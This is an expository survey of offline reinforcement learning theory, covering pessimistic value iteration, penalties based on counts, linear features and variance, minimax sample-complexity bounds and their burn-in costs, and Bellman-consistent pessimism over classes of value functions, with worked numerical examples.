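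The proof also shows that the computed value V̂_1(s₁) is a lower bound on the true value of the policy that PEVI returns, because V̂_1(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) is minus a sum of nonnegative errors. In the example, the policy has a value of at least 0.50 if the penalties hold. A user can compute this bound without knowing the best policy or how well the data cover it.

The data need not come from a fixed behaviour policy. Jin and colleagues assume only that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state follow the MDP regardless of what happened earlier. The logged actions may depend on earlier episodes, as they would if a hospital kept revising its protocol. If doctors chose treatments using patient information that affects the outcome but is missing from the recorded state, the assumption fails in a way that no count-based penalty would correct.

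### Sharing data between states

Counting records works only if each state and action recurs often. To handle larger problems, Jin and colleagues use a linear MDP, in which each state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a) of d numbers, with length at most 1, and both the rewards and the transitions are linear in it:

E[r_h | s,a] = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_h and P_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(s′).

The vector θ_h and the d functions that make up μ_h are unknown. Under this assumption the backup of any function V is also linear in the features, T_h V(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw_h, so the learner has d numbers to estimate at each step, however many states there are. PEVI estimates them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small extra term that keeps the coefficients from growing large. The regression predicts r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) from φ(s,a) over the K records of step h. The matrix

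Λ_h = I + Σ φφᵀ, where the sum runs over the K records of step h,

keeps account of how much data there is in each direction of feature space, and the penalty is

b_h(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a) ).

In Bayesian terms, with a standard normal prior on the coefficients and noise of variance 1, the square root is the posterior standard deviation of the predicted backup. If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the rest, then d is the number of pairs and the square root is 1/√(N_h(s,a) + 1). Otherwise, pairs can share data. Suppose treatments A and B have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 100 records each. Treatment C has no records, but its features are (½, ½), so its effects are known to be an even mixture of the other two. The square root is 0.10 for A and B and only 0.07 for C, because averaging two independent estimates reduces the noise. If C had its own feature,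 its square root would be 1. If C were the best treatment, the coefficient C* would be infinite because C has no records. Jiang and Xie describe coverage measures for the linear case that can stay finite here, since the data need to cover only the feature directions that the best policy uses.

Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty is valid when

β = c · d · H · √( log(2dHK/δ) )

for a sufficiently large constant c. The general theorem then gives

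V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2β Σ_h E_π*[ √( φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ ) ], with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the data cover the best policy's feature directions in a fixed proportion, the square root at each step is on average at most of order √(d/K). Summing over H steps and multiplying by β gives a loss of order d^{3/2} H² / √K, up to logarithms. When the best policy's features span only a few directions, the factor d^{3/2} drops to d.

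The factor H in β is the range of the values. The factor d comes from the dependence between V̂_{h+1} and the data. For a fixed function V, the regression error would give β of order √d · H. But V̂_{h+1} is computed from the same episodes, so it can be correlated with the noise in the state transitions at step h. The proof therefore uses a finite list of functions such that every V̂_{h+1} the algorithm could produce is close to one of them, and applies a union bound over the list. Each V̂_{h+1} contains a penalty that depends on a d × d matrix, and the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all such matrices is of order d². β scales with the square root of this logarithm, which gives the factor d.

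The constants make this penalty impractical at ordinary sample sizes. The inequalities in the proof require c to be at least about 22. With 5 states, 2 actions, one feature for each state-action pair, H = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 9,200. A pair that appeared in all 10,000 episodes would still have a penalty of 92, even though no value can exceed 10. Truncation then sets every Q̂_h to 0, so PEVI chooses between actions arbitrarily.

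### What "minimax optimal" means here

The bandit analysis fixed C* and asked for the smallest worst-case loss. Jin and colleagues put no condition on coverage, and without one the worst-case loss does not shrink however much data there is. They therefore state their lower bound for a ratio, which divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best path:

R = [ V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ] / Σ_h E_π*[ √( φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ ) ].

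For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a way of collecting the data for which E[R] is at least c₀, a positive constant that does not depend on d, H or K. For PEVI, R is at most 2β with probability at least 1 − δ.

The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to β, which is of order dH times a logarithm. The paper's abstract calls PEVI minimax optimal in this sense. The lower bound establishes that the square-root term is the right measure of uncertainty. For example, no algorithm can guarantee for all linear MDPs that the loss falls like 1/N_h along the best path instead of 1/√N_h. But the lower bound leaves open whether the loss has to grow with d and H as fast as PEVI's bound does. The constants add to the gap. With β = 9,200 as above, 2β is about 18,400, while the proof gives c₀ of at most 0.0045, about four million times smaller.

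The proof of the lower bound uses a hard problem that is close to a bandit. An episode starts with a choice among at least three actions. Action j leads with probability p_j to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives none. Later actions have no effect. The proof compares two versions of this problem. In one, the first action is slightly more likely than any other to lead to the good state, and in the other, the second action is.

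Suppose each of these two actions has 200 records and H = 10. The proof sets the difference in probability at 0.015, which is small enough that any algorithm picks a wrong action at least a quarter of the time in at least one version. A wrong first action causes a loss of 0.015 × 9 ≈ 0.14, so the expected loss in that version is at least 0.034. In general, the loss is of order H/√n, where n is the number of records of the best action. The denominator of R is of the same order, so the ratio stays above a constant.

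On this family of problems, the gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from the penalty used in the linear theorem. Jin and colleagues also run PEVI with a penalty tailored to the family. At the first step, the penalty for an action with n_j records is (H − 1)√(log(2A/δ)/(1 + n_j)), where A is the number of actions, and at later steps it is zero. The loss is then at most of order H/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the lower bound for the family. The general penalty gives a bound about HA times larger.

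The abstract also calls the learned policy the "best effort" given the dataset, saying that no other policy can do better. This claim is stronger than the theorem. In the lower bound, the problem and the dataset can depend on the algorithm, so the bound shows that every algorithm does badly on some problem and dataset. On an easier problem, another algorithm could do much better than PEVI with the same data.

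### Reducing the dependence on dimension

Computing V̂_{h+1} without the records used at step h makes β smaller. Jin and colleagues split the K episodes into H equal groups and use a different group for the backup at each step. V̂_{h+1} then depends only on groups not used at step h, so the inequality for a fixed function applies and the long list of functions is unnecessary. This reduces β from order dH to order √d · H. The earliest episodes go to the last step and the latest to the first, so V̂_{h+1} never depends on episodes collected after those used at step h. The argument therefore still works if the logged actions depended on earlier episodes.

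Splitting leaves only K/H episodes for each backup, which makes the square-root term larger by a factor of about √H. The overall effect is to multiply the bound by √(H/d). This makes the bound about three times smaller when d = 100 and H = 10, and about three times larger when d = 10 and H = 100.

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, get the smaller β without splitting. They write V̂_{h+1} as V*_{h+1} + (V̂_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}), where V*_{h+1} is the true value of the best policy. Although V*_{h+1} is unknown, it does not depend on the data, so the fixed-function inequality applies to it and gives √d · H. The difference V̂_{h+1} − V*_{h+1} depends on the data, so they still need the list of functions for that part. But if the difference is small everywhere, even a crude bound on its error is negligible.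 The algorithm is the same as PEVI apart from the smaller β.

The difference is small everywhere only if the data cover every feature direction at every step. Xiong and colleagues assume this, and they need K to be at least of order d²H²/κ, where κ measures the coverage of the worst-covered direction. Their proof therefore loses an advantage of PEVI, which needs no such coverage. They also compare PEVI with a later lower bound that is √d times the one above, leaving a gap of √d · H. The smaller β removes the factor √d, and removing the factor H requires penalties that use the variance of the next state's value.

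### Coverage off the best path

The bound on PEVI's loss averages the penalty over the best policy's path and nowhere else. Take a problem with countable states and deterministic transitions, and let (s*_h, a*_h) be the pair that the best policy visits at step h. With a feature for each pair, the bound is

2β Σ_h 1/√( N_h(s*_h,a*_h) + 1 ).

The bound does not include the counts of pairs off this path. Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property, because the bound contains the same counts as it would if someone had told the learner which path was best.

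Off-path counts can still change which policy PEVI picks. In the two-step example, if the right branch kept its mean of 0.9 but had 100 records, its value at step 1 would be 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 and PEVI would go right. If the penalties are valid, however, these counts cannot make PEVI's loss exceed the bound. A valid penalty keeps a path's computed value at or below its true value, so PEVI can pick a bad path only if the best path's computed value is low. The penalties on the best path limit how low that value can be.

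Jiang and Xie show how much this can matter with an MDP in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so the states form a tree. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and each one is a policy. Whatever the behaviour policy, at least one path makes up no more than a millionth of the episodes, so the all-policy coverage coefficient is at least a million. PEVI's bound, by contrast, depends on the counts of only 20 state-action pairs.

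The size of the tree still enters through β, however. With a feature for each pair, d is about two million and β is useless. Splitting the data by step allows a better penalty in this case, because Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply directly:

b_h(s,a) = (H − h + 1) √( log(2M/δ) / (2N_h(s,a)) ),

where M is the total number of pairs over all steps and N_h(s,a) counts only the episodes in group h. If a pair has no records there, its penalty is H − h + 1. The number of pairs is now inside the logarithm, which for the tree is only about 18 at δ = 0.05.

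When transitions are random, the best policy can follow many paths, and the bound weights the penalty for each state-action pair by how often that policy visits the pair. A state that the policy reaches in 1% of episodes adds only 1% of its penalty to the bound. A gap in the records of a rare complication therefore does limited harm, while a gap at the first decision affects every patient.

If the data do not cover the best policy, the bound can be too large to be informative. Suppose the right branch in the two-step example is the better one. The bound is then 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2, although the final reward cannot exceed 1. But as in the bandit, any other policy π can take the best one's place in the proof, which gives

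V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ min over policies π of [ V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁) + 2 Σ_h E_π[ b_h(s_h,a_h) ] ].

If the true means are 0.6 on the left and 0.9 on the right, comparing with the left branch gives a bound of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. PEVI goes left and loses 0.3. No penalty could rule out such a loss with only four records of the better branch.

The data always cover a fixed behaviour policy. Its expected penalty is at most of order H√(M/K), up to a factor of β or its equivalent, so with enough episodes PEVI does at least about as well as the behaviour policy. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes the aim under single-policy coverage as learning a policy comparable to the behaviour policy, since the data may not be sufficient to approximate the best one.

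PEVI can also do much better than the behaviour policy, because it can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose patients start with one of two treatments, both of which leave them stable, and the cheaper one earns a higher reward. In half of the records, a poor second treatment follows the cheaper one, and in the other half, a good second treatment follows the expensive one, so no patient received both the cheaper treatment and the good one. But each of those two treatments appears in half of the records, in the state where the best policy would choose it. With enough episodes, PEVI's penalties at both steps are therefore small, and it learns to prescribe the cheaper treatment followed by the good one.

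## How much data the optimal rate takes, and which penalty attains it

Pessimistic value iteration loses at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path, so a smaller penalty that is still valid gives the same guarantee from less data. For problems with finitely many states, theorists usually state the guarantee as a sample size, the number N of recorded transitions that brings the suboptimality down to ε with high probability. K episodes of H steps contain N = KH transitions. The sample sizes below omit constants and logarithmic factors unless stated.

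### Penalties from the range and from the variance

To cover the error in a backup, a Hoeffding penalty uses only the range of V, while a Bernstein penalty also uses its variance. Chen and colleagues give their orders for the discounted case:

Hoeffding: b(s,a) ≈ 1 / ( (1 − γ) √N(s,a) )

Bernstein: b(s,a) ≈ √( Var(V) / N(s,a) ) + 1 / ( (1 − γ) N(s,a) )

Var(V) is the variance of V over the next states recorded after (s,a), so the learner can compute it. In the episodic setting, H replaces 1/(1 − γ).

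In the earlier example, the slow treatment leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 1 with probability 0.3. With γ = 0.9, V could range over 10 units, but its standard deviation here is only 1.83. The table gives the half-widths of 95% intervals for the average next value, assuming V is fixed and its variance is known.

| Records | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.79 | 8.64 |
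| 100 | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 0.052 |

With 4 records, the Bernstein interval is the wider one because of its second term, which falls like 1/N(s,a) and soon becomes negligible. If the treatment always led to the same state, the variance would be zero and only that term would remain.

### Two separate savings

Early analyses with Hoeffding penalties required SC*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) transitions in the discounted setting and H⁶SC*/ε² in the episodic setting, where S is the number of states. The best analyses with Bernstein penalties require SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) and H⁴SC*/ε², which is 400 times fewer at H = 20. Changing the penalty removes one of the two extra factors of the horizon, and using all the data at every step removes the other.

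To see what the penalty contributes, add it up along the best path. If d*_h(s) is the probability that the best policy is in state s at step h, the data contain at least about K d*_h(s)/C* records of its action there. The Hoeffding penalty H/√N_h then adds up to

H √(C*/K) Σ_h Σ_s √(d*_h(s)) ≤ H² √(SC*/K),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Setting this equal to ε gives K = H⁴SC*/ε² episodes, or N = H⁵SC*/ε² transitions. With the leading term of the Bernstein penalty, the same steps give

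√(C*/K) Σ_h Σ_s √( d*_h(s) Var_h(s) ) ≤ √(HSC*/K) × √( Σ_h Σ_s d*_h(s) Var_h(s) ).

The last sum is the expected total, over an episode, of each step's variance in the next state's value. If V is the best policy's true value function and the rewards are deterministic, this total equals the variance of the policy's total reward in an episode. That reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, which is 100 when H = 20. Bounding each step's variance separately by its own range would give a looser limit of 617. The steps cannot all be highly uncertain, because once one step determines most of the episode's reward, later steps can change it only a little. The sum is therefore of order H² instead of H³, and the requirement falls to N = H⁴SC*/ε².

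The algorithm computes variances from its own estimate V̂, so the proof needs an extra step. In the discounted case, Chen and colleagues show that the average variance along the best path is at most of order 1/(1 − γ), plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average penalty. The average penalty then appears on both sides of an inequality, but only under a square root on the right, so they can solve for it.

The other power of the horizon comes from sample splitting. Rashidinejad and colleagues assumed fresh data for each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds of value iteration, and Xie and colleagues (2021) split the episodes by step, as Jin and colleagues did in their variant of PEVI. Each backup then uses only about 1/H of the data. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) analysed a Hoeffding penalty without splitting and obtained H⁵SC*/ε², which is lower by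 a factor of H. For H = 20, SC* = 20 and ε = 1, the leading terms are 1.28 billion transitions with Hoeffding and splitting, 64 million with Hoeffding alone, and 3.2 million with Bernstein.

### Rates that hold only after a burn-in

Several methods reached the optimal rate before anyone could prove it for all sample sizes. Their bounds have a second term that dominates until N is large, and the amount of data needed to get past it is the burn-in cost. Xie and colleagues, for example, had a second algorithm with the bound

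H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5 SC*/ε.

The first term dominates only when ε is below H^−2.5. At H = 20, that means a loss of less than 0.0006 in an episode whose total reward can reach 20. Reaching that accuracy takes H⁹SC* transitions, or about 10 trillion when H and SC* are both 20.

Li, Shi and colleagues removed the burn-in in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022, revised 2024). The table follows their comparison, which also includes work on pessimistic Q-learning by Shi and colleagues (2022) and Yan and colleagues (2023). In the table, d_min is the smallest nonzero frequency of any state-action pair at a given step of the data.

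| Method | Sample size | Burn-in before the rate is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| **Discounted** | | |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | Never optimal |
| Yan and colleagues, basic | SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | Never optimal |
| Yan and colleagues, variance-reduced | SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) + SC*/((1−γ)⁴ε) | SC*/(1−γ)⁵ |
| Li and colleagues | SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) | None |
| **Episodes of H steps** | | |
| Xie and colleagues, Hoeffding | H⁶SC*/ε² | Never optimal |
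| Yin and Wang, Hoeffding | H⁵SC*/ε² | Never optimal |
| Xie and colleagues, variance-reduced | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5 SC*/ε | H⁹SC* |
| Shi and colleagues, variance-reduced | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | H⁶SC* |
| Yin and Wang, Bernstein | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁴/(d_min ε) | H⁴/(SC* d_min²) |
| Li and colleagues | H⁴SC*/ε² | None |

Pessimistic Q-learning differs from the other methods in that it never estimates transition probabilities. It goes through the records one at a time. After the nth record of a pair (s,a), with next state s′, it updates

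Q(s,a) ← (1 − η_n) Q(s,a) + η_n [ r(s,a) + γV(s′) − b_n ], where η_n = (L + 1)/(L + n)

and L is the effective horizon times a logarithm. With 1,000 states and 10 actions it stores 10,000 values, whereas a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries.

A plain average would set η_n = 1/n and weight all records equally, although the early updates used a poor estimate of V. The larger η_n puts most of the weight on roughly the last n/L records. With L = 20 and n = 1,000, the newest record gets a weight of 2% instead of 0.1%. Averaging over fewer records leaves more noise, so b_n has to be about √L times the ordinary Hoeffding penalty. Chen and colleagues report that a Bernstein penalty reduces the sample size to SC*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for small ε, which is still a factor of 1/(1 − γ) above optimal.

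Variance reduction closes this gap by estimating the backup of a fixed reference function from a large batch of data and tracking only the difference between V and the reference. The burn-in comes from needing an accurate reference to keep the range of this difference small. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any such method can be optimal at every sample size and still save memory.

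### Using every record in every backup

The algorithm of Li and colleagues is value iteration on the estimated transition probabilities, with a penalty at each backup. In the discounted case the penalty is

b(s,a;V) = min{ max{ √( c ℓ Var(V)/N(s,a) ), 2cℓ/((1 − γ)N(s,a)) }, 1/(1 − γ) } + 5/N,

where ℓ = log(N/((1 − γ)δ)) and c = 144 is large enough for the proof. For episodes they use

b_h(s,a) = min{ √( c ℓ Var(V̂_{h+1})/N_h(s,a) ) + cHℓ/N_h(s,a), H },

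with ℓ = log(NH/δ) and c = 16.

The inner maximum in the first formula covers the error and also helps the iteration converge. The penalty depends on V through a square root, which is very steep near zero, so a tiny change in V could otherwise change the penalty a lot and prevent convergence. When the variance is small, the maximum equals its second term, which does not depend on V. For γ ≥ 1/2, each pass therefore multiplies the largest difference between two starting guesses by at most γ.

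Reusing the data makes V̂ and the records dependent again, which Li and colleagues handle with a leave-one-out argument. For a given state s, they build artificial MDPs that replace every recorded transition out of s with a fixed reward. The records from s affect the values of other states only through the value of s, which is a single number. A fine grid of possible rewards therefore includes one whose artificial MDP has a value function close to V̂. Each of these value functions is independent of the records from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies, and a union bound over the grid adds only a logarithm. The linear analysis of PEVI, by contrast, had to allow for a matrix of unknowns in its list of possible functions.

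Episodes bring another kind of dependence, because transitions at one step affect how many records there are at the next. Li and colleagues split the episodes into two halves. If one half contains n visits to a state at some step, they keep at most

n − 10 √( n log(HS/δ) )

randomly chosen records of that state and step from the other half, or none if this is negative. The number kept then depends almost entirely on data that the backups do not use. This costs a constant factor when n is large, but it is severe in small datasets. With H = 20, S = 10 and δ = 0.05, a state with 1,000 visits in the first half keeps at most 89 records from the second, and one with 800 keeps none.

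The discounted theorem holds for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). With S = 1,000, A = 10, C* = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the order SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) is one million transitions, a tenth of the number of transition probabilities. That is too few to estimate all those probabilities accurately, but the method does not need to, because each backup uses only the average of one value function. The required order also does not grow with A. By comparison, a learner that can query a simulator at any state-action pair needs order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions to find a policy that is good from every starting state. Data from a near-expert remove the factor A by showing which actions to consider.

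### A smaller coverage coefficient

Li and colleagues state their results with a modified version of C*:

C*_clipped = the largest value of min{ d*(s,a), 1/S } / μ(s,a) over all states and actions.

Suppose there are ten states, and the best policy spends 91% of its time in one of them and 1% in each of the others. The data contain only the best actions, with 10% of the records in each state. Then C* = 0.91/0.10 = 9.1, but C*_clipped = 1, so the sample size guaranteed to suffice is about nine times smaller under the clipped coefficient. The most visited state needs no more than an equal share of the records, because the error of an average depends on how many records it has, regardless of how often the policy visits that state.

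C*_clipped is never larger than C*. If both the best policy and the data concentrate on very few states, it can fall to about 1/S, which cancels the factor S in the sample size. Li and colleagues warn that real data often lack this structure.

They also show that no method can reliably estimate C* from the data. In their example, the first of two steps offers a choice between two actions, and the behaviour policy takes the second action with probability 1/K. With K = 1,000 episodes, C* is 1,000 if the second action is better and 1.001 if it is worse. There is a 37% chance that the second action never appears in the data, which makes the two cases indistinguishable. A user therefore cannot find out in advance how many records will be enough.

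### The lower bound and its constants

Li and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in terms of C*_clipped, and Chen and colleagues give one for the ordinary C*. In Chen and colleagues' construction, every state but one gives a reward of 1 per step and offers two actions. The action that keeps the process in the state slightly longer varies from state to state. When the process leaves, it usually moves to the remaining state, which gives a reward of at most 4/7. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the better action keeps the process in place with probability about 0.925 and the worse one with probability about 0.875.

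The exponent 3 comes from this construction. A gap of g between the two probabilities changes the value by about g/(1 − γ)², so a loss of ε corresponds to g of order (1 − γ)²ε. The process leaves with probability of order 1 − γ, so the variance of that event is also of order 1 − γ. Telling the two actions apart therefore takes about (1 − γ)/g² = 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records. Each state gets about 1/(SC*) of the data, and a good policy must get most states right, so N must be at least of order SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²).

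The upper and lower bounds have very different constants. For γ = 0.9, S = 10, C*_clipped = 2, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the theorem of Li and colleagues guarantees success with about 60 trillion transitions. Their lower bound shows only that no algorithm can guarantee a failure probability below 1/8 with 19 or fewer transitions. A hospital could not use either bound to decide whether it has enough records.

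The theoretical penalty is also too large for ordinary datasets. With γ = 0.9, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, any state-action pair with fewer than about 4,200 records gets the maximum penalty, which reduces its estimated value to zero.

### Experiments with a much narrower penalty

Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on the gambler's problem with c = 0.05 instead of the 16 in the proof for episodes. This makes the variance term about 18 times smaller and the other term 320 times smaller. In this problem, a gambler with between 0 and 50 dollars bets on coin flips that come up heads with probability 0.45. The only reward is for reaching 50 dollars, and a game lasts at most 100 flips. The dataset contains N independent samples for each balance, bet and step.

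With N = 50, the pessimistic method had a smaller loss, averaged over ten runs, than ordinary value iteration from every starting balance. It also did better at every N from 54 to 22,026, with the largest advantage at small N. On a log-log plot, its loss fell with N at a slope of −0.502, close to the −1/2 that the theorem predicts.

The slope confirms the dependence on N, which Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds share. Li and colleagues did not vary the horizon or run a Hoeffding penalty, so the experiment does not test the saving in their theorem. It also does not test partial coverage, since every bet has the same number of samples. With equal counts, a Hoeffding penalty would be the same for all bets at a given step and, apart from truncation at zero, would not change their ranking. The penalty's advantage therefore probably comes from the variance term, which penalizes bets with more variable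 outcomes.

### A bound for each individual problem

A worst-case rate can be far too pessimistic for an easy problem. Yin and Wang prove that value iteration with a Bernstein penalty, once the number of episodes n is large enough, has a loss of at most about

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d*_h(s,a) √( Var(r_h + V*_{h+1}) / μ_h(s,a) ) × 1/√n,

where the variance is over the reward and next state that follow (s,a). Their penalty is

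2 √( Var(r̂_h + V̂_{h+1}) ℓ / N_h(s,a) ) + 14Hℓ/N_h(s,a), with ℓ = log(HSA/δ).

The only coverage assumption is that the data have some chance of including every state-action pair that one optimal policy visits. The bound weights each pair by its own coverage and variance, while a bound based on C* applies the worst coverage ratio to every pair.

Consider an episode of 20 steps in which the best first action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The good state gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 19 steps, and the bad state gives none. The data contain the best first action a quarter of the time and reach the two states about equally often. Only the first step is uncertain, so the bound is about 19/√n. A Hoeffding penalty uses the full range of returns at all 20 steps, which gives a bound of about 577/√n and requires roughly 900 times as many episodes for the same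 guarantee. For a similar problem, Jin and colleagues had to set the later penalties to zero by hand. The variance term is automatically zero at those steps, leaving only the smaller term in 1/N_h.

If all transitions and rewards are deterministic, the sum is zero and the loss falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the worst case, the sum implies a requirement of H³SC*/ε² episodes, which at H transitions per episode is the H⁴SC*/ε² in the table.

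Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound of the same form for each individual problem. They use a local version of minimax risk, which compares the given problem with a slightly different one, and show that every algorithm must do badly on at least one of the two. This is much more specific than a lower bound for a whole class, but it does not imply that every algorithm does badly on the given problem. Xiao and colleagues show that even in bandits, no algorithm can be optimal on every individual problem in that stricter sense.

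The upper bound's weakness is its burn-in, which depends on the rarest state-action pair in the data. With H = 20, SC* = 20 and a pair that appears once in 10,000 episodes, the burn-in is about 800 billion transitions. Li and colleagues obtain the same leading term with a remainder that depends on C* instead of the rarest pair.

### Linear models and aversion to risk

In linear MDPs, the counterpart of a Bernstein penalty is a weighted regression. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022) and Xiong and colleagues divide each record's contribution by an estimate σ² of the variance of the next state's value. The matrix that keeps account of the data becomes

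Λ_h = I + Σ φφᵀ/σ²(s,a).

Records with predictable outcomes then count for more. If every state-action pair has its own feature, √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) is about σ/√N_h, the leading term of the Bernstein penalty. Xiong and colleagues show that β of order √d is enough with this weighting. This removes the factor H that separated their unweighted bound from the lower bound, but the result still requires a large K and data that cover every feature direction.

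For finitely many states, Chen and colleagues describe the minimax sample sizes as settled in several major models, though not in all. These results concern expected reward. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, replace the average over next states with

−(1/λ) log E[ e^(−λV(s′)) ].

A positive λ gives more weight to bad outcomes, a negative λ gives more weight to good ones, and a λ near zero gives a result close to the average. For the slow treatment, the average next value is 3.8, but this formula gives 2.16 with λ = 1.

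Bahrami and colleagues prove that any method needs at least of order

SC*_clipped ( e^(λ/(1−γ)) + e^(−λ/(1−γ)) − 2 ) / ( (1 − γ)λ²ε² )

transitions. As λ goes to zero, this becomes the familiar SC*_clipped/((1 − γ)³ε²). With γ = 0.9, the requirement is 9% higher at λ = 0.1 and about 220 times higher at λ = 1, since rare outcomes can then dominate the objective and the data must contain enough of them. Their pessimistic algorithm has the same exponential dependence for small ε, but its bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)d*_min), where d*_min is the best policy's visit frequency in the state it visits least. If the best policy never visits some state, the bound is infinite.

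## Confidence sets over functions when states are too many to count

Suppose a clinic records twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient, which gives about a million possible states. If all of them were equally likely, 10,000 records would include a new patient's exact state less than 1% of the time, and almost every recorded state would appear only once. Count-based penalties would be at or near their maximum everywhere, so they could not help rank treatments. Continuous measurements such as blood pressure make exact repeats even rarer.

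A useful method has to use records from one state to inform estimates for others. PEVI does this with linear features, but only under a strong assumption. Subtracting a penalty from an estimate can make it nonlinear in the features, and the next regression has to fit the backup of the result. Jiang and Xie note that analyses therefore usually require the backup of every possible function to be linear, which holds only in a linear MDP. PEVI also needs a valid interval at every state and action, which is hard to obtain for a neural network.

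*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) replaces these separate intervals with a set of whole value functions. The learner starts with a class F of candidate functions f(s,a), such as those a given neural network can represent, and a class Π of policies. For each policy, it keeps the functions consistent with the data and takes the lowest value that any of them gives the policy. It then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

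### Testing a function against the data

The value function of a policy π satisfies a Bellman equation. For any function f, write

T^π f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ f(s′,π) ],

where f(s′,π) is the average of f(s′,a′) over the actions that π takes in s′. The Bellman error of f is f − T^π f, and it is zero everywhere when f = Q^π. To estimate it, define

L(g,f,π) = the average over the records of ( g(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π) )².

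Testing whether L(f,f,π) is small can favor a false value function over the true one, because L also includes error from the randomness of the next state. Suppose a treatment gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, after which the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the treatment's true value is 0.45. The true value function has L = 0.101, because the treatment's target is always either 0.9 or 0 rather than 0.45. A false function that values the two later states at 0.78 and 0.22 has L = 0.056, so it does better on the test even with unlimited data.

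Xie and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the smallest error that any function in F achieves on the same targets:

E(f,π) = L(f,f,π) − min over g in F of L(g,f,π).

If F contains the best predictor of those targets, the subtracted term estimates the noise. In the example, the true function's score drops to 0 and the false one's to 0.024.

### The threshold, the lowest value and the choice of policy

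Let s₀ be the starting state, J(π) the true value of π from there, and V_max the largest possible value. The rule has three steps:

1. For each policy π, keep the set F_π of functions in F with E(f,π) ≤ ε. This set is the version space.
2. Compute J⁻(π), the smallest f(s₀,π) over all f in F_π.
3. Choose the policy π̂ with the largest J⁻(π).

If F contains Q^π for every policy in Π, the threshold in the theorem is

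ε = 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ) / N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's true value function then stays in its version space. The threshold is proportional to 1/N because it applies to a squared error. With V_max = 10, a million functions, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 43 at N = 10,000 and 0.43 at N = 1,000,000. Its square roots, 6.5 and 0.65, are in the same units as the values. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the threshold by only 20%, because most of the logarithm comes from the class sizes.

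As in the bandit proof, the loss relative to any policy π in Π is at most J(π) − J⁻(π), the amount by which the rule underestimates that policy. To bound this difference, take the function f that attains the minimum J⁻(π). Unrolling the Bellman equation along π's path gives

J(π) − f(s₀,π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × the average of T^π f − f over the states and actions that π visits.

An average is no larger than the corresponding root mean square. If C is the largest ratio of π's visit frequency to the data's, the mean squared Bellman error along π's path is at most C times its value on the data, which is of order ε because f passed the test. Up to a constant, this gives

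J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ( V_max/(1 − γ) ) √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / N ).

The number of states does not appear in the bound. C equals C* for the best policy and 1 for the behaviour policy, so with enough data the rule performs about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

C can be much larger than necessary, because the analysis only needs Bellman errors on the data to limit the average Bellman error along π's path. In a linear example with a single decision, suppose a policy encounters the features (1, 1) half the time and (1, −1) the other half. Their average is (1, 0), so data with only the features (1, 0) are enough to evaluate the policy. PEVI's guarantee requires data in both directions because it adds up a separate penalty for each state and action. When the number of actions is small, Xie and colleagues also reduce the sample size for linear problems by a factor of about d compared with PEVI.

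### Where realizability and completeness enter

The argument uses two assumptions about F. Realizability means that F contains Q^π for every policy π in Π, and it makes J⁻(π) a valid lower bound. Bellman completeness for π means that F also contains T^π f for every f in F. Without completeness, the test can fail to detect a bad function, which can make the lower bound far too low. Jiang and Xie show that the rule needs completeness only for the policy it is compared with, but needs realizability for every policy in Π.

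A three-step episode shows how a wrong value function can stay in the version space however large N is. Each step has one action, and the only reward is 0.5 at the end. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. Let F contain the true value function and a function that is zero everywhere. The zero function's targets are 0, 0 and 0.5. Its total squared error on them is 0.25, while the true value function's is 0.37. The zero function is therefore the best predictor in F of its own targets, so its score is 0 and it stays in the version space. The policy's lower bound is then 0 instead of 0.405, and the rule could choose a policy worth only 0.1.

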